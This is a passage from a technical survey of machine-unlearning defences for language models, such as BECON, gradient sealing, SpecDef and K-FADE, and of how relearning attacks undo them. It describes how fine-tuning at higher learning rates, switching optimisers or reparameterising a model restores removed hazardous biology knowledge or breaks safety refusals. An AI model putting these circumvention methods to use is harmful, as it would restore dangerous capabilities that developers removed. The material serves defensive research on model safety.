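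An invented example with two input features shows when this is possible. Suppose the features have variances of 4 and 1 in the harmful data, and 1 and 2 in the original task's data, so the condition numbers (κ) are 4 and 2 respectively. Doubling the first feature quadruples its variance, which changes the variances to 16 and 1 for the harmful data and 4 and 2 for the original task. The harmful task's κ rises to 16, so reducing its slowest error a hundredfold takes about 71 steps instead of 16. The original task's κ is still 2, and the same reduction still takes about seven steps.

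If the original task's variances had been 2 and 1, the same change would have raised its κ from 2 to 8. Zheng and colleagues observe that when two datasets vary along the same directions in the same order, no θ can raise κ for one and lower it for the other. This could be a serious obstacle for unlearning, because hazardous and ordinary biology probably share many of these directions.

Their training method adds two terms to the ordinary loss. For the original task, it penalises the difference between the Hessian's largest squared singular value and the average squared value, which brings the curvatures closer together. For the harmful task, it penalises the reciprocal of the difference between the average and smallest squared values, which pushes the smallest further below the rest. Under mild conditions and with small enough steps, each term is guaranteed to move κ in the intended direction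 at every update when used on its own.

Zheng and colleagues report that the method also worked on two kinds of deep image network, which the theory does not cover. But their definition protects only the original task, so a model could satisfy it and still be slow to learn a new task.

### Why a high condition number is not enough

A loss can fall quickly even when κ is large. In the two-weight example with κ = 1,000 and both weights starting at 1, one step at η = 1/σ₁ reduces *x* to zero and lowers the loss by 99.9%, although *y* hardly moves. An attacker who only needs a low loss is therefore almost finished after one step.

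In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual theorem in earlier work gives an upper limit on the remaining error, and the error can fall fast even when that limit falls slowly. They derived a lower limit instead. With a small learning rate, the gap between the harmful loss and its minimum after *t* steps is at least (1 − 1/κ)^t times the starting gap, minus a term that grows with the learning rate and the squared size of the gradients along the way. A defender therefore needs both a high κ and small gradients, which means placing the model on a plateau of the harmful loss.

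Their method, BECON, has a term for each. For the plateau, the training program takes a trial step of fixed length ρ in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest, and penalises the drop in that loss. To a first approximation, the drop is ρ times the size of the gradient. Booster, one of the defences Hossain and colleagues tested, uses nearly the same penalty.

Calculating the condition number directly takes too much computation for a large language model, so BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and uses the squared size of each group's gradient as a rough measure of curvature. It then raises the largest of these values and lowers the smallest. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the actual curvatures in one small part of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the condition number rose during training.

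In most of their experiments, they tried to preserve a model's refusals of harmful requests. In one, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest school mathematics. With only ordinary safety training beforehand, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. The rate was 20.1% with the condition-number terms alone, 10.4% with the plateau term alone and 3.7% with both. The plateau term made less difference when the harmless examples came from a sentiment task, where the condition-number terms alone reduced the rate from 36.3% to 12.5% and full BECON reduced it to 11.2%.

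### BECON's unlearning test

Nguyen and colleagues also added BECON to NPO and removed biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. They measured unlearning effectiveness, which is the same as forget quality in the ILU tests, where guessing scores 0.75. After three epochs of relearning, NPO's score fell from 0.74 to 0.49, while NPO with BECON stayed at 0.74. After relearning on 60 samples from the forget set, NPO scored 0.37 and NPO with BECON scored 0.64. The original model scores about 0.36, so NPO had lost nearly all of its effect, while NPO with BECON had kept roughly three-quarters.

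However, they did not test whether the unlearned model could still learn new tasks, only whether models with protected refusals could. In one test on Llama-2-7B, accuracy after fine-tuning went from 93.9% to 93.5% on sentiment, from 84.1% to 88.5% on news topics and from 18.2% to 16.0% on mathematics. The unlearning experiment used much smaller weights for BECON's terms, such as 0.005 instead of 0.1 for the condition number, so these results don't show how well the unlearned model could learn new tasks.

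The relearning attack also used only one learning rate, 10⁻⁵. When Nguyen and colleagues tried to break the protected refusals by fine-tuning on only harmful data, the model gave harmful answers 1.0% of the time at that rate, 34.3% at five times the rate and 54.5% at a hundred times. The WMDP result might be just as sensitive to the learning rate. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

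### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which Fan, Jia and colleagues applied to NPO, uses a related idea. The method looks for weights where unlearning still holds after the worst small change. If ℓ_f is the unlearning loss, ℓ_r the retain loss and δ a change to the weights, the objective is

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) ] + λℓ_r(θ)

Finding the worst δ exactly is impractical, so the program takes a step of length ρ in the direction that raises ℓ_f fastest. The term in brackets is then approximately ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖. Training therefore favours weights where the unlearning loss is low and flat.

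This resembles BECON's plateau term, but it flattens the defender's loss instead of the attacker's. NPO's gradient nearly vanishes once an answer becomes improbable, so the defender's unlearning loss could be almost flat where the attacker's loss is still steep.

The method helped NPO in Fan and colleagues' own tests but made it less resistant in Li, Tao and colleagues' comparison. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a third test in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP's biology questions at several learning rates and counted the steps needed to pass 60% accuracy. The table shows averages over three runs.

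| Model | Starting accuracy | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO, sharpness-aware | 27.5% | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 126 | 66 | 66 |

Sharpness-aware training added at most 17 steps, and at the highest learning rate this difference was smaller than the variation between runs. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, none of the four defended models reached 60% within about 500 steps, while the model without unlearning needed 93. Someone who tried only that rate might have judged all four defended models robust.

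### Removing knowledge along minor components

A developer could use the slow directions that a network already has instead of creating new ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* proposes a method for this called Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). Principal component analysis ranks the directions in a layer's activations by how much the activations vary along them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant components account for most of the variance. Unlearning mainly changed these components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Relearning reversed much less of the change along minor components.

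To explain this, the paper treats the network as approximately linear in its weights. After *T* steps of relearning, the fraction of the change that training has reversed along component *k* is roughly

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that component and *c* is a constant. Suppose training has reversed 90% of the change along a component with a variance of 1. Along one with a variance of 0.01, it has reversed only about 2%. Variance plays the same role here as curvature in the two-weight example.

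MCU removes the direction of the average activation and the leading principal components from each activation vector, then computes an unlearning loss, such as RMU's, on what remains. The researchers also combined it with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes dominant components from the gradient before each update. Another base method, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers toward being perpendicular to their original values.

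In the attack, they fine-tuned each unlearned model on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%. They split the set so that the two parts shared as little information as possible. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity material.

| Method | MMLU | Forget set after unlearning | Held-out part after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
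| RMU with MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

A model unlearned with RMU regained almost all of its lost accuracy on questions that the attack did not cover. General plasticity is an unlikely explanation because the training data contained little that would help with those questions, so the model probably still held most of the answers.

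MCU alone hardly helped RMU. It lowered accuracy after relearning by only 0.7 points, and it also lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.5 points. Adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy after relearning by 7.2 points for RMU and 5.6 for MLP Breaking, with little effect on MMLU. If dominant components were the main weakness, MCU alone should have done better. It may have done poorly because its loss excludes these components but its weight updates can still change them, as the paper acknowledges, whereas CIR acts on the updates directly.

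The rise in accuracy during relearning also makes the combination seem more effective than it is. For MLP Breaking with CIR, adding MCU reduced this rise from 17.0 points to 5.7, but half of that reduction came from the model starting with higher accuracy on the forget set.

The main experiments measure general knowledge and text prediction but not how well the models learn a new task. MCU might preserve this ability, since it does not try to slow training along the dominant components, which most new tasks presumably use. But an attacker could choose an optimiser that takes larger steps along the minor, low-variance components. The paper also argues that gradients along these components tend to cancel out across a batch. This might still slow such an attacker, because a faster optimiser cannot recover information that is missing from the gradient.

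### Sealing gradients before a capability exists

A user can also teach a model a subject it never learned. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make a chosen subject hard to teach to a model that hasn't learned it yet. They call this preemptive unlearning.

Their argument starts with a limit on how much one training step can raise the model's score on the forbidden subject. To a first approximation, this limit is proportional to the learning rate times the size of the attacker's gradient, counting only directions that affect that score. Ordinary unlearning lowers the score at release but does not limit this gradient.

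The method, Gradient-Sealed Unlearning, works as follows:

1. The program trains a disposable copy of the model on a small sample from the forbidden subject.
2. It records which units in the network receive higher inputs as the copy learns.
3. It returns to the original weights and trains the model to keep those units' inputs well below zero on forbidden text. It also suppresses forbidden answers and trains on ordinary data.

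Little or no gradient passes through a unit whose input is well below zero, so the method deliberately creates the kind of dormant units that Dohare and colleagues found in networks that had lost plasticity. Unlike those units, these should be dormant only on forbidden text.

Li and colleagues tested the reasoning with Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and 20 of TOFU's invented authors. They first trained the model on other TOFU authors, so it had never seen these 20. For each target author, they gave four facts to the defender and eight different facts to the attacker.

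The measure of learning was extraction strength (ES), the largest share of an answer that the model can complete word for word when given the question and the rest of the answer. An ES of 0.3 means the model can supply the last 30% of the answer from the question and the first 70%.

With NPO applied before the attack, the model's ES rose from 0.112 to 0.326 after the attacker's training. With RMU, ES rose from 0.032 to 0.257. The gains were almost the same, 0.21 and 0.23, despite the different starting scores. The model had never learned these facts before, so it was learning them for the first time. Methods designed to suppress existing knowledge did not prevent this.

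The defender's sample also helped predict which units would change during the attack. Units that changed most when a copy of the model learned the defender's facts tended to change most when the model learned the attacker's, with a rank correlation of 0.617. When Li and colleagues blocked the gradient through the top 10% of these units during the attack, learning fell by 24%, more than when they blocked the same number of random units. This experiment tested which units matter, not the finished defence, because the researchers controlled the attacker's gradients.

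They report that the full method resisted later training better than ordinary unlearning on WMDP and TOFU, across several families of language model. However, the seal may not be selective. All TOFU questions have a similar form, so the chosen units might help the model learn about any new author. Teaching the sealed model about authors outside the forbidden group would test this.

Their formal definition of success has the same gap. It requires the model to resist forbidden training and keep its ordinary performance, but not to learn anything new, so a model whose weights could never change would meet it.

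### Which guarantees survive a change of optimiser?

The 4,600 steps in the first example apply to plain gradient descent. With momentum methods, which carry part of each step into the next, the number of steps can grow roughly with the square root of κ instead of κ itself, so κ = 1,000 takes about 150 steps or fewer. Newton's method, which divides out the curvature, solves the same quadratic problem in one step at any κ. It is impractical for large networks, but several optimisers approximate it.

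The plateau argument has a similar weakness. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so making all gradients ten times smaller would hardly slow training. Yet Nguyen and colleagues used AdamW in their attacks on protected refusals, and BECON still resisted them at low learning rates. Something other than small gradients must have contributed, perhaps the uneven curvature or a change in the gradients' directions.

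Rosati and colleagues tested how much curvature alone can slow relearning. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor α and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers. Scores on general tests barely changed. At α = 10,000, fine-tuning with AdamW ruined the model within about ten steps on average at each of the five learning rates they tried.

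SpecDef also blocked three other optimisers when α was large enough, but Muon required a higher α. At α = 1,000 and its highest learning rate, Muon reached 60% accuracy in 140 steps on average, compared with 316 on the unmodified model, though the runs varied widely. A moderate increase in curvature can therefore speed up an attack. At α = 100,000, however, Muon failed at every learning rate tested.

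SpecDef resists relearning by removing nearly all of the model's plasticity. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that this also blocks harmless training, and they suggest that later work could make the effect selective by tying particular singular values to particular kinds of data.

### Rewriting the same model

Reparameterisation is harder to defend against. An attacker can rewrite a model to train faster without changing its answers, as with the earlier rescaling of queries and keys. In Zheng and colleagues' linear case, if θ is invertible, an attacker can multiply the features by θ⁻¹ to recover the raw inputs and their original condition number.

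Rosati and colleagues prove a more general limit for defences that preserve a model's answers while raising its curvature by any amount the developer chooses. An attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by making the model larger, at a cost that grows in proportion to the added size. On a 360-million-parameter model, undoing SpecDef took about four times as many parameters at α = 100,000 and ten times as many at α = 10 million. The added cost might deter someone with little money or expertise, but not a government or a large company.

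They extend the conclusion to any defence that works by maximising training time, though the proof does not directly cover every such defence. BECON, sharpness-aware unlearning and gradient sealing alter the model through training and have limited effects on curvature. But they also depend on gradients or curvatures, which can change even when the model's answers stay the same. Nobody has proved that these defences would still work after a rewrite designed to defeat them.

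Actually removing the knowledge gives protection that remains after an attacker restores normal training speed, because the model still has to learn the material from scratch. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, a *Deep Ignorance* model whose pretraining data had excluded hazardous biology took 126 steps to reach 60% accuracy at the highest learning rate, compared with 66 for TAR. However, the two models differ in size and pretraining, and the earlier rescaling experiment showed that an attacker can speed up filtered models too.

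## Removing knowledge again after each round of training

An attacker needs a model's weights to rewrite it, so a developer who keeps them private can instead leave the model fully trainable and remove the knowledge again after every update. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tested this with K-FADE, which computes a change to the weights once and stores it. The developer can then repeat the removal just by adding the stored change to the weights.

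### How K-FADE computes the change

K-FADE tries to make the forget set less likely while disturbing the model's other answers as little as possible. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and δ the change to the weights. For a small change, that loss rises by about *g* · δ. The disturbance is the KL divergence between the model's old and new output probabilities on the retain set, the same measure that Lee and colleagues used as their distillation loss. For a small change it is about ½δᵀGδ, where the Gauss-Newton matrix *G* describes how strongly the weights affect the model's outputs on the retain set. The change that raises the forget loss most for a given disturbance is proportional to

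G⁻¹g

Suppose a model has two weights, *G* is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, and the forget loss has a gradient of 1 for each weight. Ordinary gradient ascent moves both weights equally. K-FADE moves the second weight 100 times as far as the first, because the retained answers depend much less on it. For the same rise in the forget loss, K-FADE causes about a twenty-fifth as much disturbance to the retained answers as gradient ascent does.

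In a real model, *G* has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so it is far too large to store. K-FADE therefore treats each layer separately and builds its part of *G* from two smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. This approximation, called K-FAC, assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full matrix would have 16 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have 17 million in total. K-FADE also adds a small constant to the diagonal of *G*, since directions with almost no curvature would otherwise produce enormous changes.

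McKinney and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B in eight steps, four for each subject. At each step they recalculated *G* and used a new part of the forget set. They compared K-FADE with RMU and with ELM, which trains a model to give harmless, fluent text on the removed subject. The last column shows the average KL divergence per token from the original model on 30,000 ordinary instructions.

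| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 0.029 |

All three methods removed about the same amount, but K-FADE changed other answers least. On TOFU, a single step removed knowledge of 20 invented authors and gave a p-value of 0.85 against a control model that had never learned about them. Maini and colleagues' methods had not exceeded 0.05. However, the overlap between the model's answers and the true answers about the retained authors was only 0.52, compared with 0.98 for the control.

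### Two hundred steps undo the removal

McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned the three unlearned models for 200 steps, with eight texts in each batch. They used encyclopaedia articles from Wikitext, harmless biology papers or a small part of the forget set. All three models regained nearly all of their accuracy on hazardous biology. Wikitext alone brought RMU and ELM back to the original model's score. A general encyclopaedia is unlikely to teach a model much hazardous biology in 200 steps, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

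After training on Wikitext, less of the removed knowledge returned with K-FADE than with the other methods, but this was not the case after training on the biology papers. This is likely because K-FADE used Wikitext as its retain set when removing the biology knowledge, so it favoured changing the weights in directions that barely affect the model's answers on Wikitext. Training on Wikitext produces only small gradients in these directions, so it does little to reverse the change. The model's answers on biology papers probably depend more on these directions.

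### Adding the stored change to a fine-tuned model

To repeat the removal, McKinney and colleagues set the weights to

θ_fine-tuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_original)

The part in brackets is the stored change. Adding it lowered accuracy on hazardous biology again, even in models fine-tuned directly on part of the forget set. The change restored only some of the original effect, but K-FADE's worked better than those from RMU and ELM.

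This procedure does not make fine-tuning harder, so it preserves plasticity until the developer adds the change. But the test measured only knowledge of hazardous biology, not how much of the new task the model keeps afterwards, which matters to a customer who has paid for the training. Training on the customer's data may also have altered the model so much that the stored change no longer works, and 200 steps is a short test of that.

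The method works only while the developer controls the weights, for example by offering fine-tuning as an online service. Customers send data and get access to a model that has gone through removal again. Anyone who can download the model can train it and skip the removal. The residual structure also remains, so the developer must repeat the removal before every release.

Some removal methods have to redo more of their earlier calculations. RELOAD, the method presented in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), relies on gradients saved from training. After fine-tuning, the developer has to recalculate them over both the original and the new training data, and must therefore keep all of that data.

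### How many removals can a network take?

K-FADE's test repeated one removal once, but a company that receives deletion requests for years has to remove different material each time. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* that this becomes harder with successive removals. They use "plasticity" to mean the ability to keep forgetting, and they did not measure the ability to learn new tasks.

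They describe two ways repeated removal can go wrong. In forward failure, later removals work less well than earlier ones. In backward failure, forgotten content comes back during later removals, although nobody has shown it to the network again.

The experiments used two image classifiers, one trained on Tiny-ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-100. Each request covered either a random 1% of the training images or one whole class. Shi and colleagues tested five methods:

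- **Fine-tuning** trains on the retain set alone.
- **NegGrad+** combines this with gradient ascent on the forget set, much like GD.
- **Random labelling** trains the network to give random answers for the forget set.
- **SalUn** does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.
- **MUNBa** treats forgetting and retention as two sides in a bargaining problem and looks for an update that benefits both.

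The table shows which failures they found.

| Method | Tiny-ImageNet, random images | Tiny-ImageNet, classes | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Forward | Forward | Network damaged | Never forgot well |
| NegGrad+ | Forward | Forward | Network damaged | Forward |
| Random labelling | Forward | Backward | Forward | Backward |
| SalUn | Forward | Backward | Forward | Backward |
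| MUNBa | Forward | Both | Never forgot well | Never forgot well |

After repeated removals of random Tiny-ImageNet images, accuracy on the last forget set was on average about 33.2% higher than when the same methods made a single removal. In the class test, SalUn forgot each class well at first, but knowledge of most classes removed in requests 35 to 60 later returned.

Shi and colleagues call the problem universal, but it did not occur in half of the CIFAR-100 cases. They excluded the two networks that lost general accuracy after repeated removals, because their theory assumes that this accuracy stays stable. A developer would count that loss as a failure too.

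### The shared-subspace argument

Their explanation is that removals keep pushing the weights in the same directions. For example, suppose a model has one weight θ and predicts *x*θ when the right answer is *y*. One step of gradient ascent at learning rate η multiplies the error, *x*θ − *y*, by 1 + η*x*². If η*x*² is 0.05, the error grows by 5%. If 60 removals all act on this weight in the same way, the error grows by a factor of 1.05⁶⁰, or about 18.7.

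In a linear model with many weights, each removal multiplies the weights by a matrix A = I + M_F − λM_R and then adds a constant vector. M_F and M_R measure how strongly the forget and retain sets use each direction, and λ is the weight on the retain loss. Suppose that all the removals share a subspace *W*, a set of directions that each *A* maps into itself, and that the forget set outweighs the retain set there by at least ρ. After *n* removals, any vector **w** in *W* then satisfies

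‖Aₙ ⋯ A₁**w**‖ ≥ (1 + ρ)ⁿ‖**w**‖

If each removal in the example took ten steps instead of one, the factor would be about five trillion. Working networks do not grow like that, so something must limit the growth. Shi and colleagues see two possibilities. Later updates could avoid *W*, but new removal requests need changes in those directions, so the network would forget less well. They could instead cancel earlier movement along *W*, which would bring back the removed knowledge.

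The bound follows from the assumptions, but the claim that growth leads to failure is argued rather than proved. In the one-weight example, growth means that the model gets the forgotten answer more and more wrong. If the retain set uses *W* strongly enough, there is no growth. The proofs cover only linear models and networks whose weights move so little that they behave almost linearly. Fine-tuning on the retain set has no term that raises the forget loss, yet it also showed forward failure.

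### Other possible causes

Forward failure may have a simpler cause, which is extra training on the images before their removal is requested. A developer does not know which images future requests will cover, so those images normally stay in the retain set until then. If Shi and colleagues built their retain sets this way, which their definitions allow, the network had trained on the images in request 50 during the 49 earlier removals. The single-removal baseline had no such extra training. Training a network on the retain set for equally long, then making one removal, would show how much this matters.

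Higher accuracy on random images also doesn't always mean worse forgetting. Siddiqui and colleagues' control recognised most ordinary airplanes without being trained on them, and a retrained network would probably recognise many of the random images here. The class test avoids this problem because a network never trained on a class should never predict its label.

Backward failure in the class test is therefore stronger evidence, but it was clearest for random labelling and SalUn, which both train on random labels. If those labels can include classes that the network has already forgotten, each new removal teaches it to use some of the old labels again. That could revive an old class without showing the network any of its images. It would not explain MUNBa's backward failure on Tiny-ImageNet.

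### Two measures of repeated updates

Shi and colleagues propose two quantities for detecting these failures. They collect the weight changes from all the removals and find the direction in which these vary most, which they use as an estimate of *W*. If *u* is the change from one removal and *u_W* is the part of it along that direction, the energy ratio is

‖u_W‖² ÷ ‖u‖²

The projection coefficient is the length of *u_W* with a plus or minus sign. Suppose there are two weights and *W* is the direction of the first. A change of (3, 4) has an energy ratio of 9/25, or 0.36, and a coefficient of 3. A change of (−3, 4) has the same ratio but a coefficient of −3, so it undoes the first change's movement along *W*.

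The measurements fit the theory for both kinds of failure. In forward failures, the energy ratio fell towards zero as removals became less effective. In backward failures, the coefficient was close to zero for classes that came back and varied between positive and negative for the removals around them.

However, the falling ratio may partly result from how it was calculated. In cases of forward failure, the weight changes became smaller over time, so the early, larger ones had more influence on the estimate of *W*. Later changes would then tend to have a low ratio whatever had caused them to shrink. Scaling all the changes to the same length before estimating *W* would remove this bias. Anyone using the measure as a warning signal would also have to estimate *W* from past removals alone.

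### Learning and unlearning in turn

Shi and colleagues' networks learned nothing new between removals, whereas a model in regular use does. In *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025) studied image networks that received up to 30 requests, each to learn a task or remove one. For existing unlearning methods, they kept a small store of old examples to limit catastrophic forgetting, and deleted a task's examples when they received a request to remove it.

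Removing one task often damaged others, and learning later tasks partly revived the removed ones. After one Tiny-ImageNet task was removed, accuracy on it recovered during later learning with every existing method except SCRUB, which had ruined the network. The later tasks contained no labels for the removed classes, so the recovery probably came from structure left in the network, as it did for Siddiqui and colleagues' forgotten images.

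UnCLe uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It stores a short vector for each task, and the hypernetwork produces a separate classifier from each vector. To remove a task, UnCLe trains the hypernetwork to produce random noise instead of that task's classifier, while keeping its output for the other tasks the same. The method needs no old data.

The table gives results for Tiny-ImageNet, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. Spill is the total change in the accuracy of other tasks after a removal, averaged over removals. Relapse is the average difference between a removed task's accuracy straight after removal and its accuracy at the end.

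| Method | Kept tasks | Removed tasks | Spill | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 58.4% | 36.0% | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| BadTeacher | 52.8% | 15.7% | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| SCRUB | 19.5% | 10.0% | 9.5 | 0.7 |
| UnCLe | 55.2% | 10.0% | 0.7 | 2.2 |

UnCLe has the best balance, but relapse is an unreliable measure because it includes falls in accuracy as well as rises. On another dataset, BadTeacher's relapse was 30.5 even though its accuracy on removed tasks ended at 10.2%, so most of that change must have been further forgetting.

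UnCLe's results also suggest that removing old tasks can help a network learn new ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy on the kept tasks averaged 55.2% when UnCLe removed old tasks between learning new ones, and 50.5% when the same kind of network only learned. The difference was 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 and almost zero on two easier datasets. Adhikari and colleagues attribute the gain to restored plasticity. Some of it may come from having fewer tasks to remember, but accuracy on later tasks also improved.

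*Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) introduces LwU, a method that estimates how much each weight matters to the data to keep and to the data to delete. LwU protects weights that matter only to the data to keep, and resets those that matter only to the data to delete so that new tasks can use them. It updates weights that matter to both by raising the loss on the data to delete in a direction that should not change the loss on the data to keep.

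The reset greatly affects relearning. Vahedifar and colleagues deleted one CIFAR-100 class from an image network and then retrained the network on that class for one epoch. Accuracy on the class was 94% without the reset and 0% with it. A network that had never learned the class also scored 0%, so LwU showed no head start. But this comparison could miss a small head start because both networks scored 0%. Counting the epochs each network needs to reach, say, 50% would be a better test.

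LwU did much worse when the deleted images were a subgroup of a class it had to keep. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the subgroup stayed at 74%, compared with 24% for a retrained network. In such cases the network uses nearly all the same weights for the removed and retained images, which leaves few to reset. Removing hazardous biology while keeping ordinary biology may be difficult for the same reason.

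### Repeated removal in language models

Language models do not consistently show forward failure, and repeated removal sometimes erases too much instead. *FIT to Forget* (2026) applied gradient ascent to Llama-3-8B for 100 requests in a row, and accuracy on both the forget and retain sets had dropped sharply after 25. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) suggests that because requests often cover similar material, earlier removals have already weakened the model's knowledge of the next forget set, so applying the full procedure to it does unnecessary damage.

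*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports both patterns. It compares SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, with a version that also pushes apart the model's representations of removed and retained text. The table shows scores across four removals of news articles. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Method and measure | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, forgetting | 0.556 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 1.000 |
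| SimNPO, retained knowledge | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| With added term, forgetting | 0.839 | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.604 |
| With added term, retained knowledge | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |

SimNPO's forgetting score was much higher after the fourth request than after the first, but the model lost over a third of its retained knowledge. The added term protected that knowledge, but later removals became weaker, as in forward failure. Four requests on one dataset are too few to show which pattern is more common.

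Later removals may also undo earlier ones. In *Forgetting-MarI* (2025), a baseline that combined gradient ascent with a KL penalty tended to relearn previously removed content over three deletions. *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes "self-repair" after repeated removal requests, in which forgotten knowledge becomes accessible again, and damage that builds up in the model.

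These language-model experiments remove knowledge repeatedly without teaching the model new subjects in between. McKinney and colleagues' test comes closer, but it covers a single round of fine-tuning. A fuller test would fine-tune a model on a series of new subjects, repeat the removal after each one, and track both the new skills and the hazardous score. It could also compare adding a stored change to models fine-tuned from the original weights, where each release receives the change only once, with adding it to models fine-tuned from the previous release. In the second case, each new copy is added to whatever remains of the last one, so the changes may accumulate.

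Some developers may prefer to avoid changing the weights. *CURaTE* (2026) stores a vector for each removal request, compares each question with the stored vectors and refuses if the match is close enough. *ICCU* (2026) turns requests into short refusal rules that either filter questions or go into the model's prompt. Neither approach reduces plasticity or causes removals to interfere with one another in the weights. But, as with WISE's side memory, the removed knowledge stays in the weights, available to anyone who obtains them.
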